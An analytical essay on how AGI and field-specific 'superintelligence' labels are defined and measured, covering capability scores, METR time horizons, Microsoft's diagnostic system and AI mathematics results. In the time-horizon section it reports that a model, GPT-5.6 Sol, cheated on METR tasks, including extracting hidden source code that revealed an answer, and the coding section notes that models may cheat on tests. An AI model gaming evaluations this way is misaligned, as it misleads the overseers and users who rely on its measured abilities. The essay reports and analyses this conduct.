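Many people object that a system at Level 1 isn't AGI at all. Morris and colleagues open their paper by describing AGI as an AI at least as capable as a human at most tasks. An emerging AGI meets that description only if the human is a novice. By their own account, it also falls short of what most people mean by AGI. They say that Competent AGI, one level up, best matches most earlier ideas of AGI, including Legg's, and that OpenAI's charter describes something closer to Virtuoso AGI.

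They argue that a definition should describe a path rather than a single endpoint. They compare their levels to those for self-driving cars, which let regulators and manufacturers discuss a car that can steer itself on a highway without first agreeing on what a "real" self-driving car is. They also expect the risks to change along the way, with misuse by people the main worry at the lower levels, large-scale job losses becoming a main worry at Expert, and the most extreme dangers appearing at Virtuoso and above. A scale with only one threshold would give legislators no basis for rules until a system crossed it.

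This is a good argument for having levels, but it doesn't justify the name of this one. The self-driving scale measures progress towards self-driving cars without calling its lower levels self-driving. Its Level 1 is "driver assistance" and its Level 2 is "partial driving automation". Morris and colleagues also use a plainer name for their category, "Level 1 General AI". That name keeps the claim about breadth, which they had good evidence for, and avoids an abbreviation that most listeners associate with matching human abilities.

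### Three other bars from Google DeepMind

Shane Legg helped write the Levels paper and has since used simpler terms. In December 2025 he distinguished "minimal AGI", which can do the cognitive tasks most people can do, from "full AGI", which covers the whole range of human cognition, including things only exceptional people can do, such as founding a new branch of physics.

Minimal AGI is easier to reach than Competent AGI in one way and harder in another. A system that can't draft a patent or read an X-ray might still qualify, because most people can't do those things either. But most people can remember a correction they received that morning, so a system that forgets one has failed at something ordinary, and skill at drafting patents doesn't make up for it. "Minimal" is also a better word than "emerging" because it refers to a threshold that a system either has or hasn't passed.

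Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, set a stricter standard in an early 2025 interview, saying that an AGI should show "pretty consistent, robust behavior across the board for all cognitive tasks". He found the models of the time very strong in some areas and surprisingly weak in others, and listed reasoning, hierarchical planning, long-term memory and inventing new hypotheses among the gaps. Consistency could mean being good at every kind of task or succeeding on every attempt at the same task. A system may have either without the other, and Hassabis seems to want both. Taken literally, his standard would exclude every human, so its meaning depends on how much inconsistency "pretty consistent" allows.

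In March 2026 the company tried to fill some gaps in the 2023 scale. Burnell and colleagues propose a profile of ten faculties: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. Testers would give the same tasks to a system and to a demographically representative sample of adults.

The 2023 scale compared systems with skilled adults, but the new framework compares them with adults in general. A general sample makes sense for basic faculties such as attention, because people don't train in them professionally. But a system that reads X-rays better than 90% of adults could still be worse than nearly every radiologist. A company could truthfully report that its system beats 90% of people and let customers assume that this means 90% of professionals.

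Google also announced the framework before its tests existed, and launched a public hackathon for outsiders to build them. The ten faculties are a better list of what to test than the 2023 scale had, but they won't provide a measurement until someone runs the tests on a full range of people and models.

### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (October 2025), whose many authors include Dan Hendrycks and Yoshua Bengio, includes scores. Its standard for AGI is the abilities of a well-educated adult, which it breaks down using Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. Psychologists derived this theory from more than a century of statistics on how people's scores on different mental tests correlate. The theory puts general ability at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and dozens of narrow skills below those.

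The score covers ten broad abilities, worth ten points each. The paper lists tasks for each ability that a tester can give to a model by hand. A system that can do all the tasks scores 100% and counts as AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Points GPT-5 lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | 3 |
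| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | **43** |

GPT-5 lost the most points on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from recent experience. It scored zero on these tasks, which include recalling the gist of a story after a delay and following a user's preferences over time without a reminder. It got four points for retrieval, which covers quick recall and avoiding invented facts. It also scored low on speed, where the tasks include reading, writing, reacting and moving a pointer quickly.

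These figures allow a rough check of the label "language-based AGI". GPT-5 earned 36 of the 40 points for knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics and reasoning, the abilities that the label most naturally brings to mind. It earned 21 of the other 60. The three kinds of memory account for 22 of the 43 points it lost, and visual and auditory processing account for only ten. Somebody who knew only the label would guess that pictures and sound accounted for most of the loss. Some of the working-memory tasks involve images or sound, so the two groups overlap somewhat, but a model that can't retain what it learned yesterday has that problem in text too.

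GPT-5's score of 57% measures abilities that educated people commonly have, not the specialist skills that employers pay for. *A Definition of AGI* explicitly does not predict automation, so the score doesn't mean that GPT-5 could do 57% of jobs. Nor does it mean that developers had done 57% of the work. The score is also for a model from 2025, though *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) still took its figures for a leading model from the 2025 paper as late as November 2026. The models of 2026 are much better at unfamiliar puzzles, as their results on ARC-AGI-3 show, but those results aren't enough to work out their total scores. The largest gap was in memory, and a puzzle score is a poor guide to whether a model will remember a conversation next week.

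The choice of abilities matters as much as the choice of model. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* points out that the theory behind *A Definition of AGI* has sixteen broad abilities in one standard version, and that the paper leaves out six physical or sensory ones, including smell, touch and psychomotor skill. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same theory, but its formula for generality gives half the weight to sensorimotor ability and divides the other half equally among quantitative, fluid, visual and verbal reasoning. A system that had full marks for every mental ability but couldn't move at all could score 100% by the first method but no more than 50% by the second. The theory doesn't favor either weighting, because it describes how human abilities vary together, not how much each one should count in a machine.

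### Can strengths make up for gaps?

Adding or averaging ten scores assumes that a point in one ability is worth the same as a point in any other. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, gives the example of a system that scores 90% for processing speed and 0% for long-term memory storage. Its speed adds nine points to a total out of 100, and that total doesn't show that the system will forget everything it learns. Reynolds doubts that anyone should call such a system generally intelligent.

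Other ways of combining the scores give more weight to weak abilities. A hypothetical system might score 90% on seven abilities and 10% on the other three.

- The arithmetic mean adds the scores and divides by ten, which gives 66%. Strengths fully compensate for gaps, point for point.
- The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, which gives about 47%. Here equal *proportions* offset each other. If one ability falls by half, another has to double to make up for it.
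- The harmonic mean divides ten by the sum of the reciprocals, 7/90 + 3/10, which gives about 26%. Strengths can compensate only a little. Even if the seven strong abilities rose without limit, the mean could never exceed 33%.
- The weakest score alone gives 10%. Strengths count for nothing.

A system that scored 66% on every ability would get 66% under all four rules, so the rules differ only in how they treat uneven scores. The choice of rule also affects whether the developer of the uneven system would raise its overall score more by improving the seven strong abilities from 90% to 100% or the three weak ones from 10% to 20%.

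| Rule | Now | Perfect the strengths | Improve the weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 66% | 73% | 69% |
| Geometric mean | 47% | 50% | 57% |
| Harmonic mean | 26% | 27% | 44% |
| Weakest score | 10% | 10% | 20% |

To raise the score, a developer should perfect the abilities that already work if the rule is the arithmetic mean, but improve the weak abilities first under every other rule. If companies ever compete on a score like this, the choice of mean will affect what they build.

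Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, rescored the published profiles of GPT-4 and GPT-5 with a formula that includes all four rules:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

The s values are the ten scores, and p determines how far high scores can compensate for low ones. The formula gives the arithmetic mean at p = 1, approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and gives the harmonic mean at p = −1. As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score. Fourati averages the results over the range of p from −1 to 1 and calls this average a measure of coherence.

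| Model | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic | Coherence measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 16% | 0% | 24% |

(Fourati gives GPT-5 58%, a point more than the published total.)

The 16% depends on how Fourati handles zeros. GPT-5 scored zero for memory storage, and a geometric mean multiplies the scores together, so the result should be exactly 0%. Fourati avoids this by replacing zeros with one millionth. If the replacement were 1% instead, the same profile would get about 39%. The coherence measure of 24% includes the geometric mean and other means close to it, so it also depends partly on the replacement value.

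The rescoring does show how much a single gap can matter. When Fourati raised GPT-5's memory storage score from zero to 30% and changed nothing else, the arithmetic mean rose by three points, but the geometric mean rose from 16% to roughly 55%. A jump of that size is reasonable if memory limits everything else a system can do. Fourati believes it does, and argues that human abilities depend on each other in this way, since reasoning needs working memory and learning needs durable storage. This is plausible for people, but a machine may have other means, such as searchable notes, and it would take experiments on machines to show how far those can replace memory.

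Fourati's other evidence is that the coherence measure is closer than the arithmetic mean to results on difficult tests. Versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, nearer to the coherence measure of 24% than to the mean of 58%. But percentages on different tests have no common unit, so the closeness may be accidental. ARC-AGI-2 scores also stopped being a plausible guide to coherence in 2026, when several models passed 80%, because hardly anyone would conclude that those models had become more than 80% coherent.

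*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) is stricter still. It scores a system in each family of abilities by its worst result on any set of tests in that family. The system must then pass a threshold in every family to reach a level, so no strength can make up for a gap. That rule would suit a system that runs a pharmacy alone. For a research assistant whose work an expert always checks, it would discard most of the information, since the expert may value a system that is excellent at chemistry even if it can't tell the time.

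So the right rule depends on whether the system's user can work around its gaps. People who argue about whether GPT-5 was 57% or 24% of an AGI may agree about what GPT-5 can do and disagree only about which rule to use.

### Jagged AGI

Ethan Mollick's "jagged AGI", a term from April 2025, has no total score. When Mollick tested OpenAI's o3, it could carry out a long business assignment from one prompt, including the research, the financial plan and a mock website. But it got a slightly changed version of an old riddle wrong. In the familiar version, a surgeon can't operate on a boy because the boy is the surgeon's son, and the answer is that the surgeon is his mother. In Mollick's version, the surgeon says "I *can* operate", so there is nothing to explain, but o3 still answered that the surgeon was the boy's mother.

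The label "jagged" is useful because people normally use one skill to predict another. If a new colleague writes an excellent business plan, it is safe to assume they can also read a two-line riddle properly. The label is a warning not to reason that way about a machine, but it doesn't distinguish one system from another. GPT-4 had four zeros in its profile and GPT-5 had one, yet both were jagged. A future model with no score below 80% might still look jagged if its mathematics were superhuman.

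In "jagged AGI", the word "AGI" is more contentious than "jagged". A jagged system would fail Hassabis's consistency test, fall short of Legg's minimal AGI, and score badly under any rule that penalizes gaps. Anyone who calls it AGI has decided that its strengths make up for those gaps. Mollick's reasons for deciding this were practical. He was asking whether such systems would change how people work, which they can do without being good at riddles. Someone who takes AGI to mean a replacement for a person would call the same system jagged but not AGI.

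### How often does it have to succeed?

The scores so far mostly treat an ability as something a system has or lacks, but a model may succeed at a task once and fail at it the next time. Morris and colleagues raise this problem in disputing the claim that the chatbots of 2023 were already AGI. They argue that a model that isn't reliably correct at mathematics doesn't yet perform well enough at it. However, their own percentiles don't include a success rate.

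*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a human expert. It reports results at two levels of reliability: a model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it is expected to succeed half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it is expected to succeed four times out of five. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so the horizon is not how long the model works.

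To find the horizons, METR runs a model repeatedly on about 230 tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve:

P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

P is the chance of success, t is the time an expert needs, and β sets how steeply P falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon, h, is the value of t at which P is one half. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

In a technical note from March, METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February, a 50% horizon of 11 hours and 59 minutes. This means that the model is estimated to succeed half the time on tasks that take an expert about one and a half working days. METR reports that an adjustment "almost doubles" the model's 80% horizon to just over two hours, which implies an unadjusted horizon of a little over one hour. The same test results therefore support very different claims about what the model can do, depending on how reliable it needs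 to be. If the curve relating task length to success rate held further out, the 95% horizon would be about five minutes.

That last figure is only an illustration. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could ruin the result. Research cited in METR's note also suggests that people fail at trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts, so a definition of AGI that required 99.9% reliability would exclude the people it is meant to be modeled on.

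A stricter standard may only delay the verdict. The 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 is about an eleventh of its 50% horizon, a gap of between three and four doublings. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. At that rate, a later model would reach twelve hours at 80% about 14 months after Opus 4.6 reached it at 50%. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) puts the slower pace of 2019 to 2025 at a little less than two doublings a year, and at that pace it would take about two years. People who disagree about whether AGI has arrived for software may therefore differ by only a year or two on when it arrives.

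Part of the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons comes from failures on easy tasks. METR recalculated the curve for Opus 4.6 as if the model had succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the hypothetical record was strictly better than the real one. Without the failures on short tasks, the curve could stay high for longer and then drop more steeply, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length. Mistakes on tasks that take a person a few minutes had therefore inflated the headline figure of 12 hours a little.

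A 50% horizon is an average, and a model's success rate can vary widely between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, three attempts would produce at least one success 87.5% of the time. But retrying could help GPT-5 only on the tasks with mixed results, so no number of attempts would get it much past two-thirds of the tasks. Much of what looks like unreliability in the average is jaggedness, meaning that ability varies from task to task, and the user has to find out which third a task belongs to.

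Time horizon measurements are getting less reliable. Cotra, who works at METR, reports a 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 of 5.3 to 66 hours, and notes that many of the longest tasks have guessed rather than measured human completion times. METR considers any figure above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had until recently. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzes results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and finds that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute and thirty-minute tasks. Moving from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

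The result also depends on what counts as a success. In June METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model the organization had tested with its usual software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that revealed the answer. The 50% horizon was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours when it excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR didn't regard any of the three as a robust measurement. The choice of how to count cheating changed the result by a factor of more than twenty, twice the factor between Opus 4.6's horizons at 50% and 80% reliability.

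These results all concern tasks with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. METR expects horizons for other kinds of paid work to differ by several orders of magnitude, and warns that its human times are those of a newcomer to a project, not an experienced employee. In a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America, the models kept improving at tasks a computer can check but did worse at work that needed judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments, a task that can be done entirely in writing.

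Figures from real workplaces are lower still. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares data that OpenAI and Google have released about their own staff's use of AI with an extrapolation of METR's trend. The extrapolation puts the 80% horizon of the best models at 26.7 hours on September 1, 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes). The comparison exaggerates the gap, since METR never measured the 26.7 hours, and the ratios drop to 33 and 41 when Naam compares similar models. Some of the tasks that staff give to an AI may also be impossible for anybody. But a few impossible tasks wouldn't explain a factor of 33, and the most likely explanation is that ordinary work is messier than a test.

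In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six of the newest models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. The six included the two models that lead Epoch's overall index of AI capability. One employer's tasks can't represent all desk work, but a claim of Competent AGI would need this kind of evidence, since that level means matching skilled adults at most of what they do.

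## What do labels limited to one field, such as medical superintelligence, claim?

The chess program Stockfish plays better than any human, but people just call it a chess engine. On Google DeepMind's scale, it is superhuman narrow AI. A "medical superintelligence" would also outperform everyone in one field, so it isn't obvious what the word "superintelligence" adds.

What a one-field label claims depends partly on how big the field is. Chess has six kinds of piece and one goal, and the board shows a player everything that matters. Medicine includes taking a history, reading a scan, operating, and deciding to leave a slow-growing tumor alone in a man of ninety. A system that did all of this better than humans would need much of what people mean by general intelligence. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) uses "domain-specific superintelligence" for systems with superhuman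 depth in a bounded field, but concedes that "real-world problems rarely respect clean disciplinary boundaries". One clinical decision may involve the kidneys, the heart, drug interactions, the insurer's rules and what the patient will actually do. The paper's solution is to have many such systems work together, so a single one would not be enough.

Stockfish can only play chess, but most systems that are now given field labels run on general language models. Calling one of these systems "medical" limits only what the company claims about it, because the software can also do things outside medicine.

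### How Microsoft's system questions a patient

On October 22, 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of its diagnostic system, the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), together with a Microsoft AI post titled *Building Medical Superintelligence*. Nori, Daswani and colleagues described an earlier version of the system, and the test they built for it, in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025).

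Each case starts with two or three sentences about a patient, such as a 29-year-old woman with a sore throat and bleeding near the tonsils that antibiotics had not helped. The system can then ask a question, order a test or commit to a diagnosis. A separate language model, the Gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals a finding only when the system specifically requests it. If a requested test result isn't in the file, the Gatekeeper makes up a plausible one, because "not available" would suggest that the test was irrelevant. Another model grades the final diagnosis from 1 to 5 against the published answer. A grade of 4 or 5 counts as correct, meaning that the patient would receive largely the same care as under the published diagnosis.

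MAI-DxO has an existing language model play a panel of five doctors. One ranks the three likeliest diseases, one chooses tests, one looks for evidence against the leading theory, one objects to wasteful spending and one checks the others' work. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitizer. Without the panel, OpenAI's o3 treated a reaction to antibiotics as the likely cause, ordered a brain scan and got the diagnosis wrong, at an estimated cost of $3,431. With the panel, the same model asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests and reached the right diagnosis for $795.

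### Who the physicians were

According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO found the diagnosis in 83% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians found it in 36% when they could consult textbooks and online references, and in 22% when they couldn't. On more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

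*Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the physicians on the difficult cases were primary care doctors and general internists working alone. Outside a study, such cases usually go to specialists or teams, and the comparison included neither. In an example from Nori and colleagues, the primary care doctor's job is to suspect an undiagnosed cancer and refer the patient to an oncologist. This test would give no credit to a doctor who did that but never named the tumor.

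References made a large difference too. In the 2025 study, Nori and colleagues barred 21 physicians from using any, because the published cases are online. The physicians spent about 12 minutes on each case and averaged 20%. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, later wrote that "human doctors max out at about 20%", a line that appears in Becker's Hospital Review's *Microsoft to develop healthcare AI ‘superintelligence’*. But 20% was the average for doctors working without references, and the best of them scored 41%.

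The emergency cases are better evidence about everyday medicine. None of the patients in the 2025 test was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so Nori and colleagues could not measure false alarms or tell whether their results would apply to common conditions. IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) reports that the new cases were common ones from MIMIC-IV-ED, a database of emergency department records. The system led physicians by 33 percentage points on these cases, compared with 47 on the hard ones. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) describes a separate study in which an OpenAI model was right or nearly right in 67% of emergency cases and physicians in 55%. The AI was ahead in both studies, but the margins aren't comparable because the studies used different cases and scoring.

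The underlying models account for much of the performance. Сизов reports that GPT-5, with only a short prompt, scored 78.9% on the hard cases at about $8,400 each. MAI-DxO added roughly four percentage points and cut the cost by about $3,000. It helped the newer GPT-5.5 more, raising its score from 72% to almost 87%. On the emergency cases, though, GPT-5.5 scored about 85% with or without MAI-DxO. So a general-purpose model that people also use for email and programming did as well on ordinary emergencies as the dedicated medical system. If the label "medical superintelligence" fits either system, it fits GPT-5.5 nearly as well as MAI-DxO.

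### The medicine that nobody tested

According to Сизов, Microsoft defines medical superintelligence as outperforming today's strongest human-run health systems in both medical reasoning and coordination, at every stage of care. MAI-DxO has not met that definition, since the study compared it only with individual doctors, and only on diagnosis. Suleyman claimed only that the result was a step towards medical superintelligence.

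The company's earlier description was less demanding. In November 2025 Suleyman expected "expert-level performance at the full range of diagnostics", along with good planning and prediction in working clinics. Good specialists already perform at expert level in their own fields, so the "super" would have to come from covering all of those fields at once. *LLMs alone won't bring us medical superintelligence*, from Doximity, which runs a professional network for doctors, uses the term for something that is "more than a model". It describes a living system that gathers and checks medical knowledge and passes it between clinicians, researchers and machines, so no diagnostic score could show that someone had built one.

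The journal's cases cover a wide range of diseases, from Covid-19 pneumonia to a newborn's low blood sugar caused by a tumor. *Bottom-up Domain-specific Superintelligence* (2025) treats such breadth as essential to a superintelligent medical specialist, and uses an international classification of diseases to test models on one category at a time. But doctors also do many kinds of work, and a system could recognize every disease in the classification without being able to set a bone, adjust a prescription as a patient ages or persuade a frightened man to have an operation. EconoTimes notes that the simulated cases do not show the quality of treatment or what would have happened to the patients.

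*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, written before the October study, objects to this kind of comparison. It argues that text-only simulations make doctors compete on the AI's "home turf", and likens the usual conclusion to saying that calculators have replaced mathematicians because they calculate faster. One of its complaints, that doctors only read a summary somebody else wrote, applies less to Microsoft's test, because participants have to ask for each finding. But they still receive the findings in words. On a ward, somebody has to hear a heart murmur before anyone can report it, and patients don't describe their symptoms in the clinical language the Gatekeeper uses.

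Microsoft's next study should address some of this. At Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, patients who agree will talk to MAI-DxO in addition to receiving their normal care, and researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors'. This will test the system on real people, who forget things and contradict themselves. It can't show whether patients would do better under the system's advice, because their doctors will treat them as usual. The records in MIMIC-IV-ED also come from Beth Israel, so researchers would need to repeat any good result at hospitals with different patients.

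### Mathematical superintelligence

The startup Harmonic, which says it introduced the concept of mathematical superintelligence, used the term in 2025 both for an app and for a goal it had not reached. Its press release that year announced the "First Mathematical Superintelligence (MSI) AI App", which people could join a waitlist to use. The app was a version of Harmonic's system Aristotle, which the company said had performed at gold-medal level on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Harmonic's *How Aristotle Achieved its IMO Gold Medal-Level Performance* described the same progress as only "a meaningful step towards" mathematical superintelligence. In late 2025, co-founder Vlad Tenev wrote that mathematical superintelligence was "getting closer by the minute", according to Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* (2025).

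An Olympiad gold medal isn't superhuman, since dozens of teenagers win one every year. Aristotle's more distinctive feature is that it writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Harmonic therefore calls the system "hallucination-free", which reasonably describes a finished proof, but Lean can't check whether the formal statement is the one the mathematician had in mind. The result that prompted Tenev's remark was a proof of a variant of a problem by Paul Erdős.

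The evidence became far stronger in 2026, when the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and the company's general-purpose model, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been unproved since 1859. Lean's community certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). For this one problem, the human comparison is every mathematician of the past 167 years, a much harder standard than a primary care doctor with a textbook.

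Alpöge guided the approach to the proof until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof is therefore direct evidence of what a strong mathematician and Claude can do together. It doesn't show what Claude would have achieved with a weaker partner or none.

OpenAI's manuscripts of October 2026 involved much less guidance. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The model produced solutions or progress on 372 of them, in 722 manuscripts. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. A success rate below one in ten would be unacceptable in medicine, but it is remarkable in mathematics, because failed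 attempts don't make a correct proof any less correct.

In all these cases, people had supplied the question. Mathematicians also decide which questions are worth asking and invent the concepts needed to ask them. Riemann did both in 1859. He showed that the spacing of the primes depends on where a certain function equals zero, and he mentioned what is now called the Riemann hypothesis almost in passing. That connection helped later mathematicians as much as the hypothesis did.

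Solving problems and building theories overlap, because a hard proof may need new ideas that turn out to be useful elsewhere. If mathematicians started using concepts from Claude's proof on problems unrelated to the primes, that would be good evidence of theory-building, but it is too early to know whether they will. Some of the year's other results relied on existing theory. A panel of experts, including Michael Douglas and David Gross, accepted OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, part of the physics of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. But the panel said in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026) that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work behind the proof.

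Results from 2026 support the claim that AI systems are superhuman at proving some theorems that people have already stated. They justify the label "mathematical superintelligence" only in that narrow sense. Surpassing the best mathematicians at mathematics as a whole would also require a system to choose its own problems well, which nobody has yet shown a system can do.

### Are coding agents already AGI for programming?

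Some people similarly claim that coding agents, programs that write, run and correct software with little supervision, are already AGI for programming. "AGI" implies less skill than "superintelligence", so a system would have to match a competent professional rather than beat the best one. But it would have to do so across all of programming, or "general" would have no meaning.

If the claim is true, a company should be able to give an agent an ordinary programmer's work and notice little difference after a year. The agent would write new features, which agents already do well. It would also have to learn fifteen-year-old code that nobody documented, find out why the payment system fails on the last day of some months, and tell a manager that a feature isn't worth building. A fair comparison would be with a programmer who already knows the company's code, whereas METR's time horizons compare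 agents with newcomers.

Reliability is a bigger obstacle than it looks, because the risk of failure builds up over a long job. An agent with an 80% chance of success at each step would finish a ten-step job only about 11% of the time if nobody checked its work between steps (0.8¹⁰, assuming the failures are independent). Automatic tests can catch many mistakes, as Lean does in mathematics. But a program can pass its tests and still do the wrong thing, and a model may cheat, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's tests. Much of a programmer's job also requires judgment, where METR found the models weaker.

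Programming also has no clear boundary. Writing payroll software requires understanding tax rules, and writing software for an operating theater requires understanding what surgeons do. A system that could take on any programming job for any customer would need to learn about almost every kind of work, so "for programming" would hardly limit the claim. If the label instead means turning precise instructions into working code, it is much easier to defend, but it describes only part of a programmer's job. Forecasters sometimes use a more specific milestone, the "automated coder", for AI that could take over all the coding at an AI company.

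### A test for any field label

These cases suggest four things to ask about a field label: how much of the field the system covers, which people it outperformed, how often it fails, and how well it works just outside the field. The table gives examples of the evidence each label would need.

| | Medicine | Mathematics | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth within the field | Treatment and follow-up as well as diagnosis | Choosing problems and building theories as well as proving theorems | Maintenance and deciding what to build as well as writing code |
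| Human comparison | Specialist teams with their usual tools | The best mathematicians in each branch | For AGI, competent programmers who know the code |
| Reliability | How often it makes dangerous mistakes, including with healthy patients | How often it succeeds, and whether the formal statement matches the question | How often it finishes a job without cheating or leaving hidden faults |
| Just outside the field | What the patient can afford and will agree to | Whether a result is useful to a physicist | The customer's business and the laws that apply to it |

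Breadth is the easiest of the four to exaggerate, because a company can define the field as whatever its system does well. "Diagnostic superintelligence" would describe what Microsoft tested more accurately than "medical superintelligence", and "superintelligence at diagnosing written cases" would be more accurate still. That last claim is true, but too narrow for a company to advertise.

The right human comparison for a medical AI depends on the choice its buyer faces. Nori and colleagues ask whether AI should be compared with individual physicians or with whole hospital teams. Patients in a Boston teaching hospital have access to a team, so an AI would have to outperform the team to be superhuman for them. In a village three hours from the nearest doctor, a system that matched an average internist would be a great improvement, though it would be silly to call it superintelligent.

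How reliable a system needs to be depends on how easily someone can catch its mistakes. Lean catches a bad proof before anyone relies on it, so mathematicians can use a system that fails nine times in ten. A wrong diagnosis, however, may go unnoticed until the patient gets worse. MAI-DxO would misdiagnose 20 of every 100 patients like those in the emergency test, far fewer than the 53 the physicians would misdiagnose. But these percentages don't separate dangerous mistakes from harmless ones, and a system that missed five heart attacks could be worse than one that confused fifty harmless rashes.

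Stockfish covers the whole of playing chess, beats the world champion and hardly ever loses to a person, but it fails completely at everything else. This narrowness doesn't matter because playing chess requires no other skills, whereas medical cases often raise questions outside medicine, such as what a patient's insurance covers. The models underlying medical systems may handle such questions well, since they are general, but a study that scores only the diagnosis can't show whether they do.

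### Why companies use the word

Suleyman presents the wording as a way to be less grandiose. In Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, he rejects "narratives about a race to AGI" and says that the company is building "a practical technology" to solve concrete problems while people stay in control. On this account, naming a field sets a boundary. Engineers could make a system safer by building in such a boundary, but calling the system "medical" doesn't do that. MAI-DxO gets its best results from general-purpose models that can do much more than medicine. Harmonic's ambitions also go beyond its label, since *One month in* gives the company's long-term goal as solving advanced research problems and "verifying all of the world's reasoning".

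Companies also have a more practical reason to name a field. According to Сизов, Dominic King, who leads Microsoft AI's health work, told TechCrunch that the biggest problem in care is the growing gap between the supply of and demand for medical expertise. An ambitious goal may attract researchers and hospital partners to that problem. It also helps with sales, since Microsoft already sells dictation and radiology tools to clinicians and regards MAI-DxO as an extension of that business.

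Critics reply that "superintelligence" impresses or frightens people mostly because of Bostrom's unrestricted sense of the word, which is a stronger claim than the limited label makes. Amanda Caswell makes a simpler complaint in Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’*, written after Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk started using the term in place of "AI" on earnings calls: "Calling something 'super' doesn't make it so". Caswell wants evidence first. Microsoft has provided some, but it is about diagnosis, which is only one part of medicine.

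"Superintelligence" sounds like a kind of being, while "superhuman" describes a result, which leads readers to ask who was outperformed. This difference weakens one defense a company could give for "medical superintelligence", that people have called chess engines superhuman for decades without confusing anybody. Microsoft has used both words for the same work. Nori and colleagues (2025) discuss "superhuman performance" and then explain that they recruited only generalists and didn't let them look anything up. The company's announcement of those results was titled *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025).

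## Do the labels mislead the people who hear them?

Whether "medical superintelligence" misleads patients, doctors or hospital managers depends on what they expect after hearing it. The same label can leave people with different beliefs, because a patient may hear it once on the news while a manager reads the sales brochure and a researcher checks the study behind it. There is little direct evidence about partial AGI labels, and most of the relevant research covers what people know about "AI" and "AGI" or how they react to other names for automated systems.

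### What people understand by "AGI"

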